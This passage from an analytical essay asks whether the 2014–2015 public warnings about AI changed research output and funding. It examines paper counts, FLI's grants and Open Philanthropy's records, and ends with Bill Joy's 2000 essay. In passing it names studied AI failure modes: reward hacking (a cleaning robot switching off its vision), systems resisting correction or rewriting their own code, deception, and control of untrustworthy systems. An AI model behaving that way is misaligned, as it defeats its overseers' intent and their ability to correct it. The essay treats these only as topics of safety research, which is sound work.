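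Neither version shows a change, because Conn had no figures for the start of the year. She was writing for FLI, which had organised the conference and the letter, and she heard from people who had chosen to speak at a symposium on AI and society. Some senior researchers already held this opinion, since the 2008–2009 panel had also favoured more research on verifying what complex systems do. By the end of 2015 they were probably more willing to express it publicly, and more of them may have considered it urgent. Conn listed Bostrom's book, the conference, the open letters, the celebrities' remarks and the new money together, and did not try to separate their effects.

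Individual researchers' explanations would help to show whether the warnings influenced them, but few have given one. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who signed the open letter, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, because of Kurzweil's book and the progress he saw in his own field. In a survey comment from before the warnings, Russell advised AI researchers to take their field seriously and said it was "time to grow up". He was already convinced when Tegmark asked him to sign an article with Hawking.

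None of these researchers credited Hawking, Musk or Gates with changing their mind. This is weaker evidence against the warnings' influence than it may seem, because scientists would rather say that results persuaded them than that a celebrity did. Researchers may also not know what influenced them. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in the autumn of 2014 might remember the book but forget the tweet that led them to it. The most prominent researchers are the most likely to have left a record, but they were also the most likely to have considered the question before 2014.

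Younger or less involved researchers had more room to change their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. This does not prove that learning about AI safety causes concern, since people who are already worried may read more about it. But if it does, a student who looked up the argument after hearing Musk could have been influenced far more than Dietterich or Ng was. Such a student would not have been on a panel in 2009 or among the first to sign a letter, and would more likely appear later as a paper's author.

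## What publication counts show

Publication counts measure what researchers did instead of what they said, and they can include younger researchers, whom the statements of senior ones leave out. Their weakness is that they depend on which papers the counter classifies as AI safety and where the counter looks for them. Totals for the same years differ by a factor of nearly a hundred for these reasons.

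### Counts that begin before the warnings

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a search query for each of 11 topics and adjusted it until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015, when an effect of the warnings should have begun to appear.

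The topics that grew fit the warnings less well. Most of the growth came from explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people. Juric and colleagues thought near-term uses in transport, medicine, robotics and similar areas were mainly driving the fast-growing topics. Value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human ones, was growing quickly but still small. Little work went into two of the topics closest to what Hawking and Musk feared: reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and interruptibility, which concerns whether people can safely stop a system.

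The search also seems to have included many ordinary engineering papers. The journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems", an older AI technique, as a keyword. Few of their authors are likely to have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

AI research as a whole was also growing fast. Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), although one of the five did not meet in 2014. Juric and colleagues counted papers, not safety's share of AI research, and they acknowledged that the growing number of places to publish could bias their results. The increase they found could therefore partly or even mostly reflect the growth of AI research, as the common-cause account predicts.

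For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya instead used clusters compiled by their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which groups papers according to which ones cite each other. They found eight clusters with a large proportion of safety work, containing 15,197 papers, or about 0.8% of the papers in all AI clusters.

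Their robustness clusters, which cover work on keeping systems reliable in unusual or hostile conditions, contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and took off around 2017. Most of these papers are about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a system. The most cited include one from 2014 that reported the surprising discovery that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network label a school bus as an ostrich. A follow-up in 2015 offered an explanation and has more than 6,000 citations. The discovery accounts for both the timing and the subject of the later work, so the warnings are not needed to explain it. The dates alone could mislead, because the delay is also roughly what one would expect if researchers had heard the warnings, won grants and then published.

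The remaining clusters grew for other reasons. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data-protection law may have sped up European research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, because some people read the law as giving a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Research on teaching machines goals through human examples and feedback grew more steadily, and two of its three most cited works date from 2000 and 2004.

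Toner and Acharya also describe a cluster of 1,268 papers on superintelligence, general AI and the future of AI, the subject of the warnings. They report steady growth since 2010, which they think may reflect rising interest in AI generally. If Hawking and Musk had drawn many academics to the subject, the number of papers should have climbed faster from 2015 or 2016. Toner and Acharya did not test for a change in the trend, and they judged only about 41% of the papers relevant to AI safety, so they could have overlooked a small change, though a large one would have been hard to miss.

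Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (*AI Safety for Everyone*, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found increasing growth since 2016. They assumed that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible, but did not test this. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as a system that resists correction or rewrites its own code.

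Ethics became a more common topic at some AI conferences. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words such as "moral", "privacy" and "unemployment". These words became more common at two general AI conferences, but the results for NIPS and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, were inconclusive. At their peak, the AI and robotics conferences had only about one match for every 80 titles. The study could not have detected a change in safety research in 2015, because its word list did not include "safety" and it grouped results into five-year periods. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which uses data from the same Brazilian university, found a significant increase in ethics-related titles since 2015, but the average number of matches per paper remained low.

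None of these studies gives the most useful figure for this question, the yearly share of AI papers from 2012 to 2018 that were about safety in a narrow sense. Researchers could still calculate it, because the conference proceedings from those years are available and a language model can now sort the papers for little money. So far, the studies that use language models have only covered papers from 2019 or 2020 onward.

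### The rise after 2023

One such project, completed in 2026, used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro first counted the safety papers, then looked at whether they deal with racism. They concluded that safety research hardly ever does.

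| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021 | 31 (0.7%) | no yearly figure |
| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | no yearly figure |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), before NeurIPS | not covered |

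The percentages are shares of all accepted papers, so the growth of the conferences does not explain the rise. The two counts agree closely but are not very independent, because both rely on models from DeepSeek, use similar categories and include the same three large conferences. Silva and Oduro also had a model from a different family classify a sample. The two models nearly always agreed on which papers to keep for closer reading, but agreed less well on whether safety was one of a paper's main aims.

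More than 90% of the safety papers at the three conferences date from 2024 or later. The steep rise began about ten years after Hawking's first article and little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The papers' topics also suggest that chatbots prompted the rise. Silva and Oduro counted 422 papers on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 on training models to behave as people want. They found that safety research had shifted towards attacking and constraining language models. Researchers could not have done most of that work in 2015, however worried they were about AI.

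Much of the safety research is also only loosely related to the danger that Hawking described. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, only 28 are mainly about deception by AI, keeping control of untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. Interpretability, the largest topic with 761 papers, could help people keep control of very capable systems, but researchers also study it out of curiosity or to make models work better.

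If the warnings had led researchers to work on safety, the resulting papers would normally have started appearing by about 2018, allowing time to win grants and publish. In 2019, only nine of 2,701 papers at the three conferences were about safety. Even if the warnings had led to all nine, they would have changed very little of what leading machine-learning researchers published.

That limit applies only to those conferences and that definition. Much early safety work appeared in workshops, online drafts and blog posts. Juric and colleagues noted that a good deal of interesting research never reached peer-reviewed outlets, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. A database built to help donors compare safety organisations lists 92 technical papers for 2019, ten times the conference count.

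### How definitions change the totals

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted far more papers because it used a much broader definition of AI safety and looked well beyond a few conferences. It included work on ethics, robustness and governance, and found about 1,800 papers in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). ETO also lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, and says these make up 21% of the world total (ETO's figures for AI safety). That implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 at the three conferences in the same six years.

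Neither total is wrong, because they use different definitions of AI safety. ETO explains in *How we define AI safety* that it had to write its own definition because no authoritative one existed. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems", and put general reliability and explainability in a separate category. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted both as safety, so their category is wider. They also found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which suggests that the boundary between the two fields reflects how researchers work.

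A narrow definition based on the research plans of the 2020s may undercount work from the early years. Few systems in 2019 were highly capable by later standards, so a paper on making an image classifier reliable would probably have gone into the reliability category even if its author was worried about superintelligence. The wide definitions overcount, since they include thousands of papers whose authors had no such worry. Counts of titles and abstracts can't reliably show why people wrote their papers, which one would need to know to detect an effect of the warnings.

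### Why six researchers wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

For a few influential papers, the authors' reasons are on record. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from designing an AI system badly. They used the example of an office cleaning robot:

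- It might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only the cleaning (side effects).
- It might switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It might throw away something valuable because it cannot ask about every object (scalable oversight).
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket while learning (safe exploration).
- It might use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

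The paper became the second most cited work in Toner and Acharya's cluster on the future of AI, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

Dario Amodei, one of the two lead authors, did not mention Hawking, Musk or Gates when he explained his motives in an interview for FLI that August (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had worked on speech recognition and noticed that systems which did very well on clear American speech failed badly with accents or background noise. Then Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas. He became more concerned as researchers began to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to control physical equipment. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study failures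 in the kinds of system that people were already building.

His account leaves out an important conversation on 27 October 2013, when Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the paper's authors, discussed the dangers of advanced AI at length with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, and Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research. In the published summary (MIRI, 2014), Amodei and Steinhardt call one of Yudkowsky's examples implausible. In that example, an AI told to maximise smiles fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Karnofsky also thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

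In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser how he would interest other researchers in AI safety. According to notes published by MIRI, he would talk about "bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems" and point out that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems. *Concrete Problems* made essentially the same case two and a half years later. So three months before Hawking's first article, two of the paper's authors were already interested in the subject, and one of them had its main argument.

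The public debate did affect how Chris Olah, the other lead author, and his co-authors presented the work. Introducing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that AI safety had received a lot of public attention, but that most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". In the paper, he and his co-authors cite Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated the debate, and argue that accidents can be discussed productively without such scenarios. The warnings may have made them feel a stronger need for a sober alternative. The publicity may also have made Google more willing to publish a paper on the subject under its name, though none of them reported this.

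*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had several sources of funding. Google employed three of the six authors. FLI's grants programme, which Musk paid for, supported Paul Christiano, who also did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly for OpenAI. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post with the same title, described four of the authors as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Musk's money therefore helped one author, but the paper relied mostly on people who already knew each other and on a company with its own reasons to study unreliable software.

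Another early paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, also built on earlier work. The Future of Life Institute (2016) noted that it came out shortly before *Concrete Problems*. In it, researchers from DeepMind and Bostrom's institute studied how to interrupt a learning system without unintended consequences. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, had published a report on a related idea, *Utility indifference*, in 2010.

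### The case for a delayed effect

Someone who believes the warnings mattered could reply that papers are a poor measure of their effect so soon afterwards. A student who took up AI safety in 2015 might have finished a doctorate around 2020 and begun supervising others a few years later. In that way, the warnings could have helped create a small group of people ready to lead the field when chatbots made it popular.

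The conference data give this argument some support. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, either through an author's employer or in the acknowledgements. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link. The field began with a small organised group, and most of the growth came later from outside it. Some members of that group became very influential. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, whose researchers wrote or co-wrote 51 of the safety papers from 2019 to 2026.

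But the argument holds only if the warnings enlarged the early group, and the histories of Amodei and Steinhardt suggest that they did not. The acknowledgements provide little evidence either. Open Philanthropy is listed as a funder in 120 of the papers and FLI in only eight, but FLI's low number is unsurprising because its 2015 grants would have paid mostly for papers that came out before the count begins.

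Even a large delayed effect might have made little difference to when the field grew. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from nine to 999 in the seven years to 2026, nearly doubling each year on average. If existing researchers caused all this growth by training new ones, and the warnings doubled the size of the early group, then half of the papers in each later year would be due to the warnings. But the field would have reached each size only about a year sooner than without them.

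Existing researchers probably did not cause all the growth, which makes the likely effect of the warnings smaller. About five in six of the 2026 papers had no known link to a safety organisation or funder, and chatbots gave any machine-learning researcher a new system to attack, explain or correct. Most of these newcomers are much more likely to have entered the field because of ChatGPT than because of anything Hawking said in 2014. Some may still have learned the subject from existing researchers' papers or students, which their affiliations and acknowledgements would not show.

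## What funders' own records show

Funders have to explain their decisions to donors and applicants, so they often leave dated records of what persuaded them. Two decisions from 2015 are well documented. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the same programme. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Its records are the better test of whether the warnings changed funders' decisions, because it was studying AI risk before Hawking's first article and published its reasons as they changed.

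### Musk's $10 million

CSER (2015) announced Musk's gift on 15 January, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended and four days after FLI published the open letter. Applications for the money opened a week later, according to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

Musk gave the experts' agreement as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announcement, which also appeared in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). That summer, FLI repeated in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that this agreement had moved him to fund the programme. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had been worried since about 2012 and had told Tegmark in the autumn of 2014 that he might fund research. The letter may have turned a possible gift into a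 definite one, or only given him a good occasion to announce it.

Kingdon's theory predicts that advocates have a proposal ready before anyone decides to fund it. FLI published its research priorities four days before Musk's gift and then based the grants programme on them. But Musk had made a tentative offer before the priorities were published, so FLI may have written them partly with him in mind.

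Musk's gift offered researchers almost as much money each year as the field's two main institutes had between them. FLI planned to award about $6 million in a first round. Open Philanthropy explained, when describing its own grant, that the terms of the gift required FLI to pay this out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. In an overview of the field from the same year, Open Philanthropy put FHI's annual budget at about $1 million in 2013 and MIRI's revenue at $1,237,557 in 2014.

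Musk's money does not explain the growth in 2015, however. Farquhar attributed most of that year's increase to MIRI's expansion and to the first safety researchers at companies. FLI paid out about $2.6 million in research grants in 2015, but Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing until 2016, when they spent just over a third of the first round. On that assumption, the grants account for up to $2.5 million of the $3.3 million by which the field's spending grew in 2016. The warnings could have helped MIRI raise money in 2015, but these figures can't show whether they did.

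### The first grants competition

About 300 researchers and teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 AI safety grant program, asking for nearly $100 million in total. FLI chose 37 of them with the help of 16 reviewers. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, although the grants it lists add up to about $6.7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a later figure of $6.5 million.

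The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy that Oxford and Cambridge would share. This would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Bostrom's centre and two projects at MIRI received about 27% of the money, so a good part of the gift enlarged groups that already existed.

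Most of the other recipients were academics. Russell received $342,727 to study how machines could learn human values, and Dietterich received $200,000 for systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate. Other grants covered autonomous weapons, the effect of AI on the economy, and software that explains its decisions. Many were small. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would together be enough to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

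The number of applications shows that many researchers would work on AI safety if paid, or would at least describe their work that way, but it doesn't show that Hawking or Musk had persuaded them. Francesca Rossi, who then led the main international AI conference organisation and won $275,000, said the programme filled a gap in international funding. She had joined FLI's scientific advisory board that January, so she was not a neutral judge, but her explanation is plausible. If researchers already wanted to do this work but had nowhere to apply for money, an unknown donor could have attracted many of the same proposals.

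Musk's fame probably helped with publicity. *Wired*, TechCrunch and Mashable reported the gift before applications opened, and some applicants may have learned of the programme that way. FLI also mentioned the fears of Gates, Musk and Hawking in the first paragraph of its July press release. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) began with the same three men, then explained that the grants were for more practical matters, such as who should get the ticket when a robot runs a red light. FLI could have asked its applicants how they had heard of the programme and what they had otherwise planned to work on. Their answers would have been some of the best evidence on whether the warnings drew researchers in.

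### What the grants produced

Grant recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops by the end of 2016, according to the *2016 Annual Report* (2017) of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) adds 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops for the following year. That makes about two papers per grant over two years, a respectable number for grants of this size. But FLI's count may include papers that recipients would have written without the grants.

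In a review published about a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy's staff sorted many of the grants by how useful they looked and whether the work would have gone ahead without the competition. Several recipients belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

| Type of grant | Number | Would the work have happened anyway? |
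|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement given |

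These groups add up to 29, so at least eight grants received no such judgement. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in many of the ratings because its staff had not studied the projects in depth. It had also helped fund the programme, which gave it some reason to be generous. Even so, it thought only nine projects were both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. If that is roughly right, the competition created a modest amount of new research, and much of the rest of the money supported people who were already committed.

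Open Philanthropy also said in the review that it had become more concerned that some researchers described their proposals as safety work but went on with what they would have done anyway. This problem applies to any count of papers or applications. Open Philanthropy was also surprised by how little many of the projects cost. A typical three-year project had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

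Deep learning was under-represented among the grants, although it was the main reason AI was advancing quickly. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. Open Philanthropy suspected that the grant terms were part of the reason. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it allowed no more than 15% for universities' overhead costs. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Researchers in deep learning, the busiest part of the field, may have decided that a small grant was not worth a long application.

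### Who stayed in the field

There seems to be no full count of how many first-round recipients kept working on AI safety, but the second round of grants offers a partial check. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $2 million from Musk to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Two of the ten lead researchers, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Owain Evans of Oxford, had also led projects in 2015, according to the list in FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

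Two out of ten is a poor guide to how many stayed, because some of the first grants were still running in 2018, other funders had entered the field, and researchers who lost the competition could carry on anyway. Some recipients did continue. Christiano and Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Grace ran the large surveys of AI researchers. But all three had been interested in AI safety before they received the money, so their later careers are weak evidence of whether the grants recruited anyone.

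Interest was still high in 2018, when 181 teams asked for $47 million. Both figures were well below those for 2015, but the 2018 grant round covered a narrower subject and had only a third as much money available.

A better study would compare the weakest proposals that won grants with the strongest that lost. The two groups should have been similar beforehand, so any later difference in their research would probably be due to the grants. With so few people near the cut-off, the study could detect only a large difference. It would also measure the effect of the money, not the effect of the warnings.

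### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

GiveWell's staff had been discussing AI risk for years when Hawking signed his first article. They spoke to people from MIRI and to Tallinn in 2011, and Karnofsky published a critique of MIRI's work in 2012. The long conversation with Yudkowsky, Amodei and Steinhardt followed in October 2013. In 2014 the staff began asking senior computer scientists for their views, interviewing Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, on 19 February, Russell on 28 February and Dietterich on 28 April. The first two interviews took place more than a month before Hawking's article.

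Open Philanthropy was trying to find out why the arguments about AI risk had interested so few mainstream computer scientists. If experts had good reasons for ignoring the arguments, a funder should know them before spending any money. When Open Philanthropy learned that FLI was planning a conference on the same subject, it paused this work, apart from reading Bostrom's book and some of the replies to it. Steinhardt attended the conference in Puerto Rico on its behalf, along with Howie Lempel, who ran its work on global catastrophic risks.

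In a progress report that March, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". It said the open letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise thought AI carried real risks and that useful research could begin. The letter helped to convince Open Philanthropy that the cause was important and worth funding. Musk's $10 million gift, however, left it unsure whether there was still much for another donor to do, a consideration it called "crowdedness".

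Musk's funding could have kept another funder out of the field. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy still ranked AI below biosecurity, for which it wanted to hire a full-time specialist, and level with geoengineering and the risk from solar storms.

Open Philanthropy decided to contribute because Lempel and Amodei, by then one of its technical advisers, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones without money. Around May, it told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it set the amount at $1,186,000 at the review panel's meeting in late June. The extra money also let FLI support one-year and two-year projects and still use all of Musk's $6 million, which it had to spend evenly over three years.

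About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without this grant, though FLI might have funded some of them by giving the others less. Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy thought none of the ten would have advanced without him.

By September, GiveWell was reporting that Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI risk. It said the field was changing rapidly, with more interest and projects, and might now need a full-time specialist. Open Philanthropy had already begun working with a contractor, Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition. It also regretted the time it had put into the FLI grant, which had slowed its search for a biosecurity specialist.

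The larger commitment came in 2016. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that Dewey was now working on AI risk full-time and that two senior staff members would give it much of their time. He set targets of at least $10 million in grants for biosecurity, criminal justice and farm animal welfare, but none for AI, where he mainly wanted to prepare for later grants. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI another $100,000 that year for its general costs, according to *Future of Life Institute general support*.

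### Experts, money and fame

Open Philanthropy relied on the letter, the conference, its own advisers and the quality of the applications. It did not give public statements by Hawking, Musk or Gates as a reason for any of these decisions. This roughly fits Haas's view that uncertain decision makers turn to people with recognised credentials.

Karnofsky gave the fullest explanation of the 2016 decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years, on the scale of the industrial revolution. He had once doubted that such early research could be useful, but conversations about specific technical problems had changed his mind. He considered the cause neglected "despite recent media attention".

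He saw that attention as partly a danger. He thought raising the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media stories. Those stories could lead to premature regulation, which could make AI researchers hostile to the whole subject. He also listed the interest of "some high-profile people" among the reasons to doubt that the cause was neglected, so for this funder celebrities' interest was, if anything, a mild argument against giving.

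These accounts may be biased, because a grantmaker that prides itself on careful reasoning would rather credit experts than celebrities, and FLI's staff reviewed several of the accounts before publication. But the dated 2014 interviews show that Open Philanthropy was asking what experts thought before the warnings began.

Open Philanthropy also read the letter rather generously, as support for more funding whatever the signatories believed. It admitted that it did not know whether they meant to support research on losing control of AI, which was only one of many topics in the attached priorities. If they did, it reasoned, the risk deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so, which was also a reason to prepare. Open Philanthropy was probably inclined to fund the field already, and the letter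 removed its main doubt.

The warnings could still have mattered indirectly if they helped bring about the conference and the letter. But Tallinn alone paid for the conference, and he had been worried about AI long before 2014. Hawking's article helped mainly by bringing Tegmark and Russell together, which did not depend on anyone reading it. The clearest path from a public warning to a new funding decision began with Musk's August tweet, which brought him to FLI's notice. His money created the competition that attracted Open Philanthropy's first grant and introduced the funder to Dewey's work. This depended on Musk being rich as well as famous, and Tegmark could probably have reached him without the tweet.

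Without the warnings, the letter or Musk's money, Open Philanthropy would probably have continued its interviews and might have reached the same conclusion a year or two later. It might also have found too few experts willing to say publicly that the research was worthwhile. The letter showed immediately that enough experts were willing, which private interviews could have established only slowly. Open Philanthropy's records therefore support the modest version of the claim that the letter and Musk's money changed behaviour, but not the claim that the warnings themselves did.

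In early 2016, a year after Gates's answer on Reddit, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to speak to 35 AI and machine-learning researchers they did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent people who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Many of the researchers were fairly sympathetic to the subject, but most did not seem to have spent much time on it.

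### Other private and public funders

Two other large commitments came in December 2015, and there is little evidence that the warnings mattered to either. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre on the future of intelligence. Academics at CSER, who had been working on AI risk before the warnings, developed the proposal, so the common-cause account explains the grant at least as well as the warnings do. OpenAI's backers said they would spend up to $1 billion, though slowly, as Lashinsky (2015) reported in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*. Musk's worry about AI clearly helped to create OpenAI, but he had held it privately for years, and there is no record that his public remarks persuaded the other backers. The pledge was also for building AI, and safety was only part of its purpose. It may have reduced support for FLI, since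 Karnofsky noted in 2016 that Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI.

Government agencies had far more money than any of these donors. The clearest sign that one of them responded comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to Open Philanthropy's review, Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. This was a small change, and it again came through the letter and a respected insider. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over public funders than it had thought.

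Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the publicity around FLI's competition and an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It had no specific evidence of the link, and DARPA had an obvious reason of its own to want this research, since soldiers need to know when to trust a machine.

The NSF's overall budget does not show a change in priorities. The agency expected spending on its division for information and intelligent systems to stay level in fiscal 2016, at about $195 million, and asked for $207.2 million for 2017, according to AI Impacts. The division's share of the NSF's computer-science spending stayed at about 21% throughout. These totals would not reveal a shift towards safety research within the division. The successive drafts of the call that Russell commented on would be better evidence, because they would show whether the NSF had planned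 to ask for this research before the letter appeared.

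## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and what followed it

Fourteen years before Hawking's first article, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could make human beings extinct. His essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. The warning led to little that lasted in AI, but it did have a lasting effect on nanotechnology, which people who mention the essay today often overlook.

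Unlike Gates, Joy was never widely known to the public, but engineers knew his work well. He had led the design of Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, co-founded Sun Microsystems and, as its chief scientist, worked on the programming language Java. President Clinton had made him co-chairman of a committee on information technology policy in 1997, according to Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*.

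### A conversation in a hotel bar

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined him and John Searle, a philosopher who studied consciousness, in a hotel bar. Kurzweil argued that technology would improve faster and faster, and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor, and he left with part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

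One passage that Kurzweil quoted disturbed Joy more than the rest. Its author argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines made better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy still thought the reasoning had some merit. When he raised these worries with the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

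In the summer of 1999, a physicist told Joy that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving in about 2010. He now thought they could keep improving until 2030, when computers would be a million times as powerful, and he believed that would be enough to build an intelligent robot. Like Musk later, he became alarmed after talking to someone who expected the technology to work.

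### Machines and organisms that copy themselves

Joy most feared self-replication. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." An engineered germ could do the same, and so could an intelligent robot able to build others.

For nanotechnology, Joy relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the subject widely known. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. If some escaped and could use living things as raw material, they might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem. Joy did not share Drexler's view that it was manageable.

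Joy also thought that these technologies would be much harder to control than the weapons of the 20th century.

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| What a builder needs | Rare materials, secret knowledge or large facilities | Mainly knowledge |
| Who develops the technology | Mostly governments, for military use | Mostly companies, for profit |
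| Who could cause a disaster | Mainly states | Small groups or individuals, on purpose or by accident |

Joy overstated this contrast. Replication was not a new danger, since the germs in older biological weapons also copy themselves. His stronger point was that mass destruction might soon need much less money and equipment. That was more plausible for genetic engineering, which companies were already selling, than for assemblers or intelligent robots, which nobody had built.

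### The atomic scientists and relinquishment

Joy believed the physicists who built the atomic bomb had waited too long to control what they were making. They began because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, argued that the United Nations should know about atomic weapons before it began operating. Joy suspected the project simply had too much momentum to stop. After the war, Oppenheimer and others proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan that followed, and an arms race began.

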